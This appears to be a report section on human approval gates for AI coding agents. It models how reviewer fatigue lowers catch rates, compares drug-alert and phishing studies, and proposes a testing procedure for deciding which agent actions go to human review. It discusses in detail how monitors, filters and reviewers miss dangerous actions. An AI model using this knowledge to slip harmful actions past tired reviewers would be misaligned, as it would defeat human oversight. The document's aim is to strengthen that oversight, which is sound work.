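Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, since nobody reviewed the cases in the study. On that assumption, Claude Sonnet 5 needed review on 29.6% of cases to reach a 76% accuracy target, while GPT-5.4 needed it on 39.2%. The two systems were almost equally accurate when working alone (72.5% and 72.8%), but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

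Chatrath and colleagues recognise that reviewers may do worse on the harder cases that a cutoff sends them, and want future evaluations to measure reviewers' performance directly. But they keep the 90% fixed however many cases a reviewer has already handled, so in their main results an extra review costs only its fee. If reviewers do tire, the gap between the two systems is wider than those results suggest, because GPT-5.4's reviewers would have a third more cases to read and would probably read each one less well.

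They also calculate how accurate reviewers must be for each system to meet the target. Sonnet 5 would need reviewers to get at least 68% of cases right, and GPT-5.4 would need 81%. An employer that doesn't know its own reviewers' accuracy curve can similarly calculate the minimum catch rate for approval requests. If each request carries $10 of expected harm and takes 25 cents of reviewer time, review is worthwhile as long as the catch rate stays above 2.5%.

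Economists' models of AI and work also mostly leave out reviewers' accuracy. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that the effort of checking grows at least in proportion to output. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, checking a task more thoroughly takes more effort, but the hundredth task is no harder to check than the first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that checking will become expensive relative to automation, because experts are scarce and mistakes take time to show up, and that companies will respond by deploying unverified work. In the formula above, this means that the wage w rises while the catch rate stays the same.

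*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) includes a limit on how much people can check. If machines can check 20% of the work and people have time for half of the remainder, 60% gets checked. But the model explicitly leaves out how people divide their attention among the items. When the workload doubles, the model's reviewers check a smaller share of it as well as before, whereas a person at an approval gate can keep answering every request without reading it.

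The exception is Turan's simulation, in which the reviewer is perfect up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 and the dollar values above, an extra request at the start of a 20-request session would have no attention cost. At the start of a 50-request session it would cost $5, because reliability falls from 100% to 50% over the session. Turan chose these numbers without fitting them to real reviewers, but a flat stretch followed by a decline is at least as plausible as a straight line.

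The calculation changes when an automated check screens the actions first. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the value of a second check depends on how well it catches the first check's misses, not on its overall accuracy. If a person reviewed only what a classifier as good as Anthropic's had allowed, the expected harm per request in the example would fall from $10 to about $1.10. If the reviewer caught 5% of the classifier's misses, as testers did, each review would prevent about 6 cents of harm and take 25 cents' worth of time.

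### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The attention cost is for one extra harmless request at the start of a 50-request session.

| Change to the example | Time per request | Attention cost | Harm averted by 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 | $1.20 | $56 |
| Wage of $45 an hour | $0.13 | $1.20 | $56 |
| 20 seconds per request | $0.50 | $1.20 | $56 |
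| Catch rate falls only to 11% | $0.25 | $0.60 | $70 |
| Catch rate stays at 17% | $0.25 | $0 | $85 |
| Catch rate falls from 60% to 28% | $0.25 | $3.20 | $222 |
| 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous | $0.25 | $0.12 | $6 |
| Average harm of $100,000 | $0.25 | $12.00 | $556 |

If the curve is flat, an extra request takes no attention away from the others. Perhaps more surprisingly, the row for a reviewer who starts at 60% shows that needless requests do the most damage to good reviewers, because they have more accuracy to lose. Someone who approves everything is already paying no attention, so extra requests can't reduce it.

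The value of the session depends on when the catch rate falls, even if its starting and ending values stay the same. If the drop from 17% to 5% happened over the first 10 requests, the 50 reviews would avert $32 of harm. If it happened over the last 10, they would avert $80. An extra request at the start would cost $1.20 in attention either way, so an employer who knows only the early and late catch rates can price that request but can't calculate what the session is worth.

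Breaks can recover some of the loss. If a break after the 25th request restored the catch rate to 17%, the session would avert $70.60 of harm instead of $55.60. That $15 gain equals the cost of a ten-minute break at $90 an hour. If recovery took half an hour, the break would cost $45 and wouldn't pay for itself, unless the reviewer was going to stop for lunch anyway. A break also halves the attention cost of an extra request at the start, to 60 cents, because the extra request only lowers the catch rate for requests before the break.

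But the $1.20 figure may be too low, because some of the damage may last beyond the session. In Murad and colleagues' study, physicians responded less to an alert when they had seen many others in the previous 90 days. If approval requests have a similar effect, a needless prompt today also lowers the catch rate next week.

So far the example has ignored false rejections, which become less frequent if the catch rate falls because the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting. The attention cost is then

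q·H·[c(1) − c(n+1)] − (1 − q)·L·[f(1) − f(n+1)].

Suppose the reviewer's d′ stays at 0.8, the rough estimate for Anthropic's testers. As the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the false rejection rate falls from 4.0% to 0.7%. If each false rejection wastes two minutes of the developer's time, or $3, the extra request saves 10 cents by making the reviewer less likely to refuse harmless actions later. But the reviewer may refuse the extra request too, which costs 12 cents on average, so the two effects roughly cancel. For the saving to offset the full $1.20, a false rejection would have to cost about $37, or 25 minutes. That could happen if the agent was working overnight and the refusal stopped it.

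### Harms too large to average

An average of $10,000 could come from 999 mistakes that cost $1,000 each and one that costs $9 million. A company that has recorded 100 such mistakes has probably never seen the $9 million one. It would estimate H at $1,000 and put the attention cost at 12 cents instead of $1.20.

A company that couldn't survive a $9 million loss shouldn't treat it as equivalent to 9,000 small ones, even when the average is right. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on risk, in addition to the reliability target. The limit could be a maximum probability for some severe event, or a cap on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases (conditional value at risk).

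Suppose 1 request in 100,000 would ruin the company if approved, and its developers answer 10,000 requests a year. With no review, the chance of ruin is about 9.5% a year. If reviewers catch 5% of the ruinous requests, the chance falls to 9.1%, and if they catch 17%, it falls to 8.0%. Getting it below 1% would require catching about 90%, which reviewers who perform like Anthropic's testers could not do even when rested.

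### Drug alerts and phishing

Two earlier studies compared the time people spend on warnings with the harm at stake, and they came to opposite conclusions. In *The national cost of adverse drug events*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018) estimated what it costs American hospitals when clinicians wrongly override medication alerts. They scaled up from a random sample of 40,990 adult inpatients at a Boston hospital, who had about 1.64 million medication orders, to the country's 29.7 million adult hospital discharges in 2014. They took their other inputs from published research.

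The basic model estimated 78.8 million alerts and 5.5 million inappropriate overrides, which led to about 196,600 injuries. Treating the preventable injuries would cost between $871 million and $1.8 billion. Clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours responding to the alerts, which cost $16.9 million. Each alert therefore took an average of 8 seconds of staff time, costing 21 cents, compared with $11 to $23 per alert to treat preventable injuries from inappropriate overrides.

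The estimate extrapolates from one hospital to a whole country, and some of the injuries might have happened anyway, since patients are also injured after justified overrides. But Slight and colleagues left out lawsuits and the harm to patients themselves, so the true cost could well be higher. The $871 million can't all be attributed to lost attention, because clinicians wrongly override alerts for many reasons besides the number of alerts. But if the number of alerts accounted for just 2% of it, lost attention would still cost hospitals more than the minutes spent on alerts.

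Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, asked whether computer users gain anything by following security advice. Herley's test was that advice is worth following only if the effort costs less than Δp·H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of being harmed and H is the harm. One common piece of advice was to read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

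About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim spent 10 hours recovering, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much. Herley valued the time of 180 million American adults at twice the minimum wage, which put the cost of checking at $15.9 billion a year and the cost of victims' time at $96 million. Direct losses to phishing added perhaps $60 million, and banks absorbed most of that.

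Putting the two studies next to the invented example shows which input matters most.

| | Time | Cost of the time | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug alert (Slight and colleagues) | 8 seconds | $0.21 | $11–$23 |
| One day of checking web addresses (Herley) | 60 seconds | $0.24 | $0.0015 |
| One approval request (invented values) | 10 seconds | $0.25 | $10 |

The harm figures aren't strictly comparable, because the drug-alert figure covers only harm that clinicians failed to prevent and the phishing figure covers only victims' time. But review time costs almost the same in all three rows, while the expected harm differs about ten-thousandfold between the first two, so the result depends mostly on the expected harm per request, q·H. An employer can measure wages and review times fairly accurately, and the drop in the catch rate can't exceed the initial catch rate. The base rate and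 the average harm could each be wrong by a factor of ten, which could make the attention cost wrong by a factor of a hundred.

An employer can still draw some conclusions without knowing q·H exactly. With the 12-point drop in the example, lost attention costs more than the reviewer's time if q·H is above about $2.08. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, that threshold corresponds to an average harm of about $2,100. Many companies could say with some confidence whether their average harm is higher than that.

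Herley's explanation of why people exaggerate the value of warnings also applies to approval prompts. Security experts tend to describe the worst case, which for phishing is about 270 times as bad as what the average user suffers. Anyone who justifies a prompt by pointing out that the command could delete a database is likewise considering H and ignoring q. Herley also argued that warnings compete with each other, because people with no effort to spare can attend to one piece of advice only by neglecting another. Herley didn't estimate the size of this attention cost.

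Herley concluded that users were rational to ignore the advice, partly because the banks would cover their losses. Developers who approve actions may be in a similar position. Suppose a developer personally bears 1% of the harm from a dangerous action, and the company or its customers bear the rest. Carefully reading the first request of the session takes 25 cents' worth of the developer's time and averts $1.70 of expected harm, but less than 2 cents of that harm would have fallen on the developer.

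## How many actions to send to review, and what restores accuracy

Developers who bear little of the harm won't read more carefully just because their employer wants them to, but the employer controls which requests they see. Sending fewer requests saves time and attention, and can also increase the number of dangerous actions that reviewers stop.

### When more review catches less

The number of dangerous actions a reviewer catches equals the number they receive multiplied by their average catch rate. Sending more actions to review increases the number of dangerous ones they receive, but lowers their catch rate if they tire. If the catch rate falls by a larger factor than the number of dangerous actions rises, the reviewer catches fewer in total.

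Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous actions among many harmless ones. A detector scores every action for risk, sends the riskiest to a reviewer and lets the rest go ahead. The reviewer's catch rate again falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, and the dangerous requests are spread evenly through the session.

| Requests sent | Dangerous actions among them | Average catch rate | Expected catches |
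|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 14.7% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 7 | 11.1% | 0.78 |
| 50 | 8 | 11.1% | 0.89 |

Sending the reviewer 50 requests instead of 20 raises the number of dangerous actions among them from six to seven, or 17%, but lowers the average catch rate by 24%, so the reviewer catches fewer of them while doing two and a half times the work. If the extra 30 requests contained two dangerous actions instead of one, the reviewer would catch about the same number under either policy.

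This can't happen if the added requests are as dangerous as the rest. With a constant share q of dangerous requests, the expected number of catches is q × [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)], so each further request adds to the total. Even a reviewer whose catch rate has dropped to 5% stops a few more dangerous actions by carrying on, though perhaps too few to justify the time. Catches fall only if the added requests are safer than the others and push those others later in the session, when the reviewer is less attentive. In the example, a 21st request that arrives at a random point needs about a 5% chance of being dangerous to make up for the attention it takes, compared with an average of 30% for the first 20.

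Order therefore matters when requests differ in risk. A reviewer who handled the riskiest 20 requests first and the other 30 afterwards would catch 0.97 dangerous actions on average, compared with 0.78 if the requests were mixed. An employer can sort a queue of requests from many agents this way, but a developer working with one agent can't, because the agent waits for each answer before it continues.

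Even the best of these policies lets nine of the ten dangerous actions through. Raising the reviewer's catch rate would stop far more of them than choosing the ideal number of requests. A reviewer whose catch rate fell from 60% to 28% would catch 3.2 of the ten with 20 requests and 3.1 with 50.

### Turan's simulation

Turan studied this tradeoff using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Most were hard to classify because they were ambiguous (such as installing a package), disguised a destructive command, or looked alarming but were harmless. A guard used fixed rules and a language model to give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and sent every action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer.

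The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)],

where C is the reviewer's capacity and reliability is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. Turan tried different thresholds to find the share of actions sent to review (the escalation rate) that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
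|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the best review rate, compared with about 47 when the reviewer sees every action. In a separate calculation that ignored fatigue, the cheapest policy was to send almost every action to a person.

These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed. If the curve were flat, sending everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through.

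Treating a fresh reviewer as perfect is also very generous, since Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Multiplying the whole curve by 0.17 would not change the best escalation rate, because catches would fall in proportion at every threshold, but it would reduce the benefit. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would stop about 10% of dangerous actions at the best rate and 7% when reviewing everything.

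The order of the actions also affects the results. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the list, full review at a capacity of 25 would let about 51% of them through under the formula. Turan's 57% implies that they came somewhat later in the list, which makes full review look worse.

An employer shouldn't adopt 64% or 72% as a target. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. If an agent proposed 1,000 actions a day, a 64% escalation rate would send 640 requests to a reviewer who, in the model, starts to tire after 10 or 25.

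### Where the idea comes from

Turan says that none of these mechanisms is new. The basic point goes back at least to *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), which studied people in places such as flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor alerts a human operator. Sorkin and Woods treated the machine and the person as one combined detector whose two parts work from partly overlapping evidence. Designers usually chose the alert threshold that gave the machine alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the pair, and that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when setting it.

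Suppose Anthropic's two-stage classifier sent the actions it flagged to a human reviewer, and an agent proposed 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous. The first stage alone would send the reviewer about 890 requests, 47 of them dangerous. Both stages together would send 81, about 42 of them dangerous. With the first stage alone, the reviewer would see about an eighth more dangerous actions but have eleven times as many requests to review. They would catch more dangerous actions only if their average catch rate fell by less than about a ninth.

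More recent work on "learning to defer" trains a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most of it assumes that the expert's accuracy is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, considers both the case and how many the expert has already judged, because each case it passes on makes the expert less reliable on the next.

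Tests of FALCON used sets of images and simulated experts who warm up over the first few cases and then tire. For one set of everyday photographs, the experts started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% and could eventually fall to 40% or 50%. FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods, whatever share of the images the AI handled. Combining the AI and the expert also worked better than using either alone.

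These declines are much steeper than any in the mammography studies. The simulated experts are also as likely to err on an easy image as on a hard one, and they don't recover during a session. FALCON suggests that an approval gate's threshold needn't stay fixed. The gate could require a higher risk score to interrupt someone for the fiftieth time than for the first.

Reviewers' capacity can also be treated as a simple limit on how many alerts each person receives. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that distributes fraud alerts among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. It estimates each analyst's chance of being wrong about each alert, then looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost of errors that keeps every analyst within their limit. This cut the cost of errors by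 an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The simulated analysts are as accurate on their last alert as on their first, so someone still has to set a limit low enough to keep real analysts accurate. But an employer can use such a limit without knowing the whole accuracy curve.

### What each remedy is meant to fix

Besides sending fewer requests and giving reviewers breaks, an employer can change what reviewers see and how they have to respond. Each remedy addresses a different cause of declining accuracy, and each has a different sign of failure that the employer can check for.

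| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing low-value requests | Too many requests, or too few that matter | Reviewers catch no more of the seeded dangers that still reach them |
| Sorting requests by severity | Serious and trivial requests look alike | Reviewers miss more dangerous actions that carry a low label |
| Hard stops | Approval by habit | Legitimate work stalls, or users find a way round the stop |
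| Tailored limits | Rules that interrupt normal work | Audits find dangerous actions that a tailored rule allowed |
| Changing the look of prompts | Familiarity with the prompt | The catch rate rises and then drops back, or people refuse more harmless requests too |
| Automated filtering | Too many requests and too little real danger among them | Audits find dangerous actions that the filter passed |

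### Removing low-value alerts

Warnings can be useful, so removing them has a downside. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported that alerts improved prescribing. An employer who removes review requests is assuming that reviewers will make better use of the ones that remain.

In January 2014, a Baltimore hospital switched off drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians cancelled in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

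Acceptance rose, but clinicians may not have been paying more attention. The researchers separately analyzed orders that triggered only one alert, so they could tell which warning the clinician was responding to.

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted | Alerts after | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
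| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

Clinicians accepted nearly twice the share of interaction alerts after the change, but the hospital had removed the milder alerts, which clinicians probably had less reason to accept. The records from before the change didn't distinguish severe alerts from intermediate ones. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the milder alerts would have raised the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9% without any change in attention.

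Duplicate alerts are a better test because the hospital didn't change them. Clinicians accepted 7.7% of them both before and after the change. They accepted a smaller share of allergy alerts afterward, the opposite of what the hospital had hoped. Earlier studies of alert reduction had inconsistent results, and two found no change in acceptance.

The reduction may have been too small to change clinicians' habits, since one order in six still triggered an alert. Duplicate alerts made up 77% of the remaining single alerts and appeared even for drugs that doctors routinely reorder several times a day, so clinicians still had good reason to expect an irrelevant warning.

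The hospital did save about 50 hours over five months, at 8 seconds per alert, because about 22,600 fewer orders triggered alerts. But the number of orders that clinicians cancelled after an alert fell from about 3,280 to 2,910, and the researchers didn't check whether the missing cancellations would have prevented harm. Removing trivial approval requests is probably worthwhile just to save time, but an employer shouldn't count on reviewers to read the rest more carefully.

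### Sorting alerts by severity

At the Baltimore hospital, warnings about duplicates, allergies and interactions could appear in one window, in the same font and colour. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two other academic hospitals that used the same checking service for their interaction alerts. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Over a year and 71,350 alerts, clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at that hospital and 10% at the other.

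They accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital, compared with 34% at the second. A hard stop at the first hospital left them no choice, so the 100% doesn't show that they read more carefully. The acceptance rate for moderately severe alerts is more informative, and it was 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. But the hospitals had different ordering systems and staff. Paterno and colleagues didn't follow one hospital before and after it introduced severity levels, so some of the gap may have existed already.

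Severity labels take reviewers almost no time to read, and evidence from Swedish emergency departments suggests that staff use them to decide what needs a quick response. The benefit depends on the labels being right. An employer can test the effect of wrong labels by planting the same dangerous actions in the review queue with a low label and with no label, then comparing how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss many more of the mislabelled actions, any rule that rates dangerous actions too low will lead them to miss some they would otherwise have caught.

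### Hard stops

A hard stop blocks an action instead of prompting someone to confirm it. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version in a randomised trial, published in 2010, at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic that makes dangerous bleeding more likely when taken with it. Clinicians in one group could order the combination only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient process, that the patient needed it. The other group got the hospitals' usual safeguards.

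Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reports that clinicians went ten minutes without reordering the drug after 57.2% of the new alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, and the most convincing because the trial was randomised. But every dropped order counted as a success, even though some patients need both drugs.

Four patients in the hard-stop group waited up to three days for a drug they needed, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None came to harm, but the university's review board ended the trial early. The new alert appeared 194 times, so it led to roughly 85 more dropped orders than the usual safeguards would have. Whether that justifies the four delays depends on how many of the dropped orders would have caused bleeding.

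Hard stops probably work because they make approving a request more trouble than refusing it. They don't require reviewers to be more alert, so they suit reviewers who approve by habit. An approval gate might require the user to type the name of the database the agent wants to delete, or to get a colleague's approval. If this took an extra minute at $90 an hour and raised the catch rate by 44 percentage points, as in the trial, it would pay for itself on any request with more than about $3.40 of expected harm, before counting the cost of delays.

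The hospitals applied the hard stop to only one drug combination. If a coding agent triggered a hard stop every few minutes, users would soon learn to paste in the required text, or would turn the prompts off. Hard stops therefore suit a few kinds of action that are irreversible and seldom legitimate. An employer can look for signs of pasting and disabled prompts by recording how long people take to complete the extra step and how many sessions run without prompts.

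### Tailored alarm limits

A hospital can also adjust alarm limits to the patient. A heart rate of 125 may be alarming in one person but normal in another who has just left surgery. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of software that prompted nurses to make such adjustments in a 56-bed intensive care unit. When a nurse had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or the patient had been over the limit for more than a fifth of that time, the monitor suggested changing the limit, and the nurse decided whether to do so.

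The alarms the software covered fell by 4.7%, from about 92 to 87 per bed per day. Heart rate, breathing and blood pressure alarms fell by 9% to 16%, but blood oxygen alarms didn't change. After the software arrived, fewer nurses said they had encountered someone ignoring an important alarm.

Five fewer alarms a day are unlikely to have made nurses noticeably more attentive. The nurses had also just been trained on alarms, which could have changed their survey answers. Ruppel and colleagues didn't measure how quickly nurses responded, and the study had no comparison group. Its team included staff of Philips, which makes the software. The study provides fair evidence that alarms fell slightly, but weak evidence that nurses responded better.

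The equivalent at an approval gate is to suggest that the user write a rule allowing a command after they have approved it several times. The rule has to be narrow. Many Claude Code users had already exempted programs that can run almost anything, which removes the prompts but also most of the protection. Treating repeated approval as evidence of safety is also risky, because someone who clicks without reading will repeatedly approve a bad command just as readily as a good one. An employer can have a second person check each proposed rule, and can regularly audit a sample of the actions the rules allow.

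### Changing how a warning looks

People also stop noticing a warning because it always looks the same. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, showed people security warnings over a five-day working week while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. It declined much less for warnings whose appearance kept changing, for example by adding a symbol, turning red or moving slightly as they opened.

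They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw privacy-permission warnings when they installed apps on their own phones. People who always saw the same design heeded the warnings much less by the end. Those who saw changing designs also became less careful, but more slowly, and still heeded the warnings at a high rate after three weeks. The university's summary, BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), puts the improvement at 20 percent.

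Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people saw a dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a related experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by a factor of three. Approval prompts pose the same problem because the frame stays the same while the command inside it changes. These results also suggest that the number of prompts itself matters, which was hard to establish from the drug alert studies.

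Varying the design is worth trying because it is cheap and adds little reading time. However, the rate at which people heed warnings doesn't measure whether they have become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A jiggling red box might make them refuse more of everything, which the harmless twins in a seeded test would reveal. Three weeks is also a short time for someone who uses an agent every day. If the effect comes from novelty, it may fade once people have seen all the designs, so an employer needs to repeat the test after a few months.

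### Filtering before a person sees the request

An automated filter can remove most harmless requests before they reach a person, so the person sees fewer requests and a larger share of them are dangerous. Both changes should help, but in Yan's experiment, people who saw a filtered list were no stricter than those who saw everything.

A filter's accuracy on obvious dangers is a poor guide to its accuracy on ambiguous ones. On Turan's hard cases, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones, and a stronger language model helped only modestly. Anthropic's classifier did much better on plainly dangerous commands, blocking 89% of them.

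The employer also has to decide what happens to a flagged action. Asking a person to approve it can be less safe than blocking it automatically. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked.

Both stages of Anthropic's classifier would flag 81 out of 10,000 actions, about half of them dangerous. Blocking them all would stop about 42 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A reviewer with a 17% catch rate would stop only 7 of the 42 dangerous actions, so blocking is better if missing a dangerous action does at least 1.2 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. If the reviewer caught two-thirds, as players of the browser game did, a miss would have to do about 3 times as much harm for blocking to be better.

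These ratios would rise to about 120 and 290 if dangerous actions were a hundred times rarer. They would still be well below the ratio in the earlier pricing example, where a dangerous action did $10,000 of harm and a needless refusal cost $3. For most coding work, it seems better to block flagged actions by default and let the user appeal when the agent can't find another way. If users win nearly every appeal, either the filter is too strict or users have started to appeal by habit. The employer can audit a sample of appeals to find out which.

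People are still better judges than filters when the answer depends on what the user wants. A filter may detect a command that deletes a database, but it can't determine whether a manager is ready to send a particular message to a customer.

### A procedure for one approval gate

An employer could combine these results as follows.

1. Define in writing which actions count as dangerous, and estimate the expected harm from each kind. Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the cautious one marked 45 of the 125 actions as safe while the pragmatic one marked 87. Without a written definition, real reviewers may disagree as much.

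2. Decide what doesn't need a person. Let the agent take actions that are easy to undo, and keep a log of them. Put hard stops on the few kinds that are irreversible and seldom legitimate. Run an automated filter on the rest, and block what it flags unless the user appeals.

3. Among the remaining actions, ask a person only where they know something the filter doesn't, and where the harm they are likely to prevent exceeds the cost of their time and attention. Label these requests by severity.

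4. Compare a small number of requests with a larger one. Run the same seeded dangerous actions through the detector at a strict and a loose setting, and record what share it sends to a person at each. This takes no reviewer time. Then assign sessions to the two settings at random, measure the reviewers' catch rate in each, and multiply the two shares. In the first example, the strict setting sends 60% of dangerous actions and reviewers catch 14.7% of those, so the gate stops 8.8% of them. The loose setting stops 70% × 11.1%, or 7.8%. The employer doesn't need to know the base rate for this comparison, but the seeds do need to resemble the real dangers.

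5. If the results are too close to call, choose the smaller number, because it costs less. Most employers will end up here. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 14.7% to 11.1% takes about 1,360 seeds at each setting.

6. Try one remedy at a time in a random half of sessions. Keep it if reviewers catch more seeded dangers and the harm this prevents outweighs the cost of any extra refusals of the harmless twins.

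7. Choose a minimum catch rate before testing begins. If reviewers miss it even in short sessions, stop counting the gate as protection, and spend the money on backups, tighter limits on what the agent can reach and a better filter. Repeat the tests whenever the agent or the filter changes, since either can change how often a request is dangerous.
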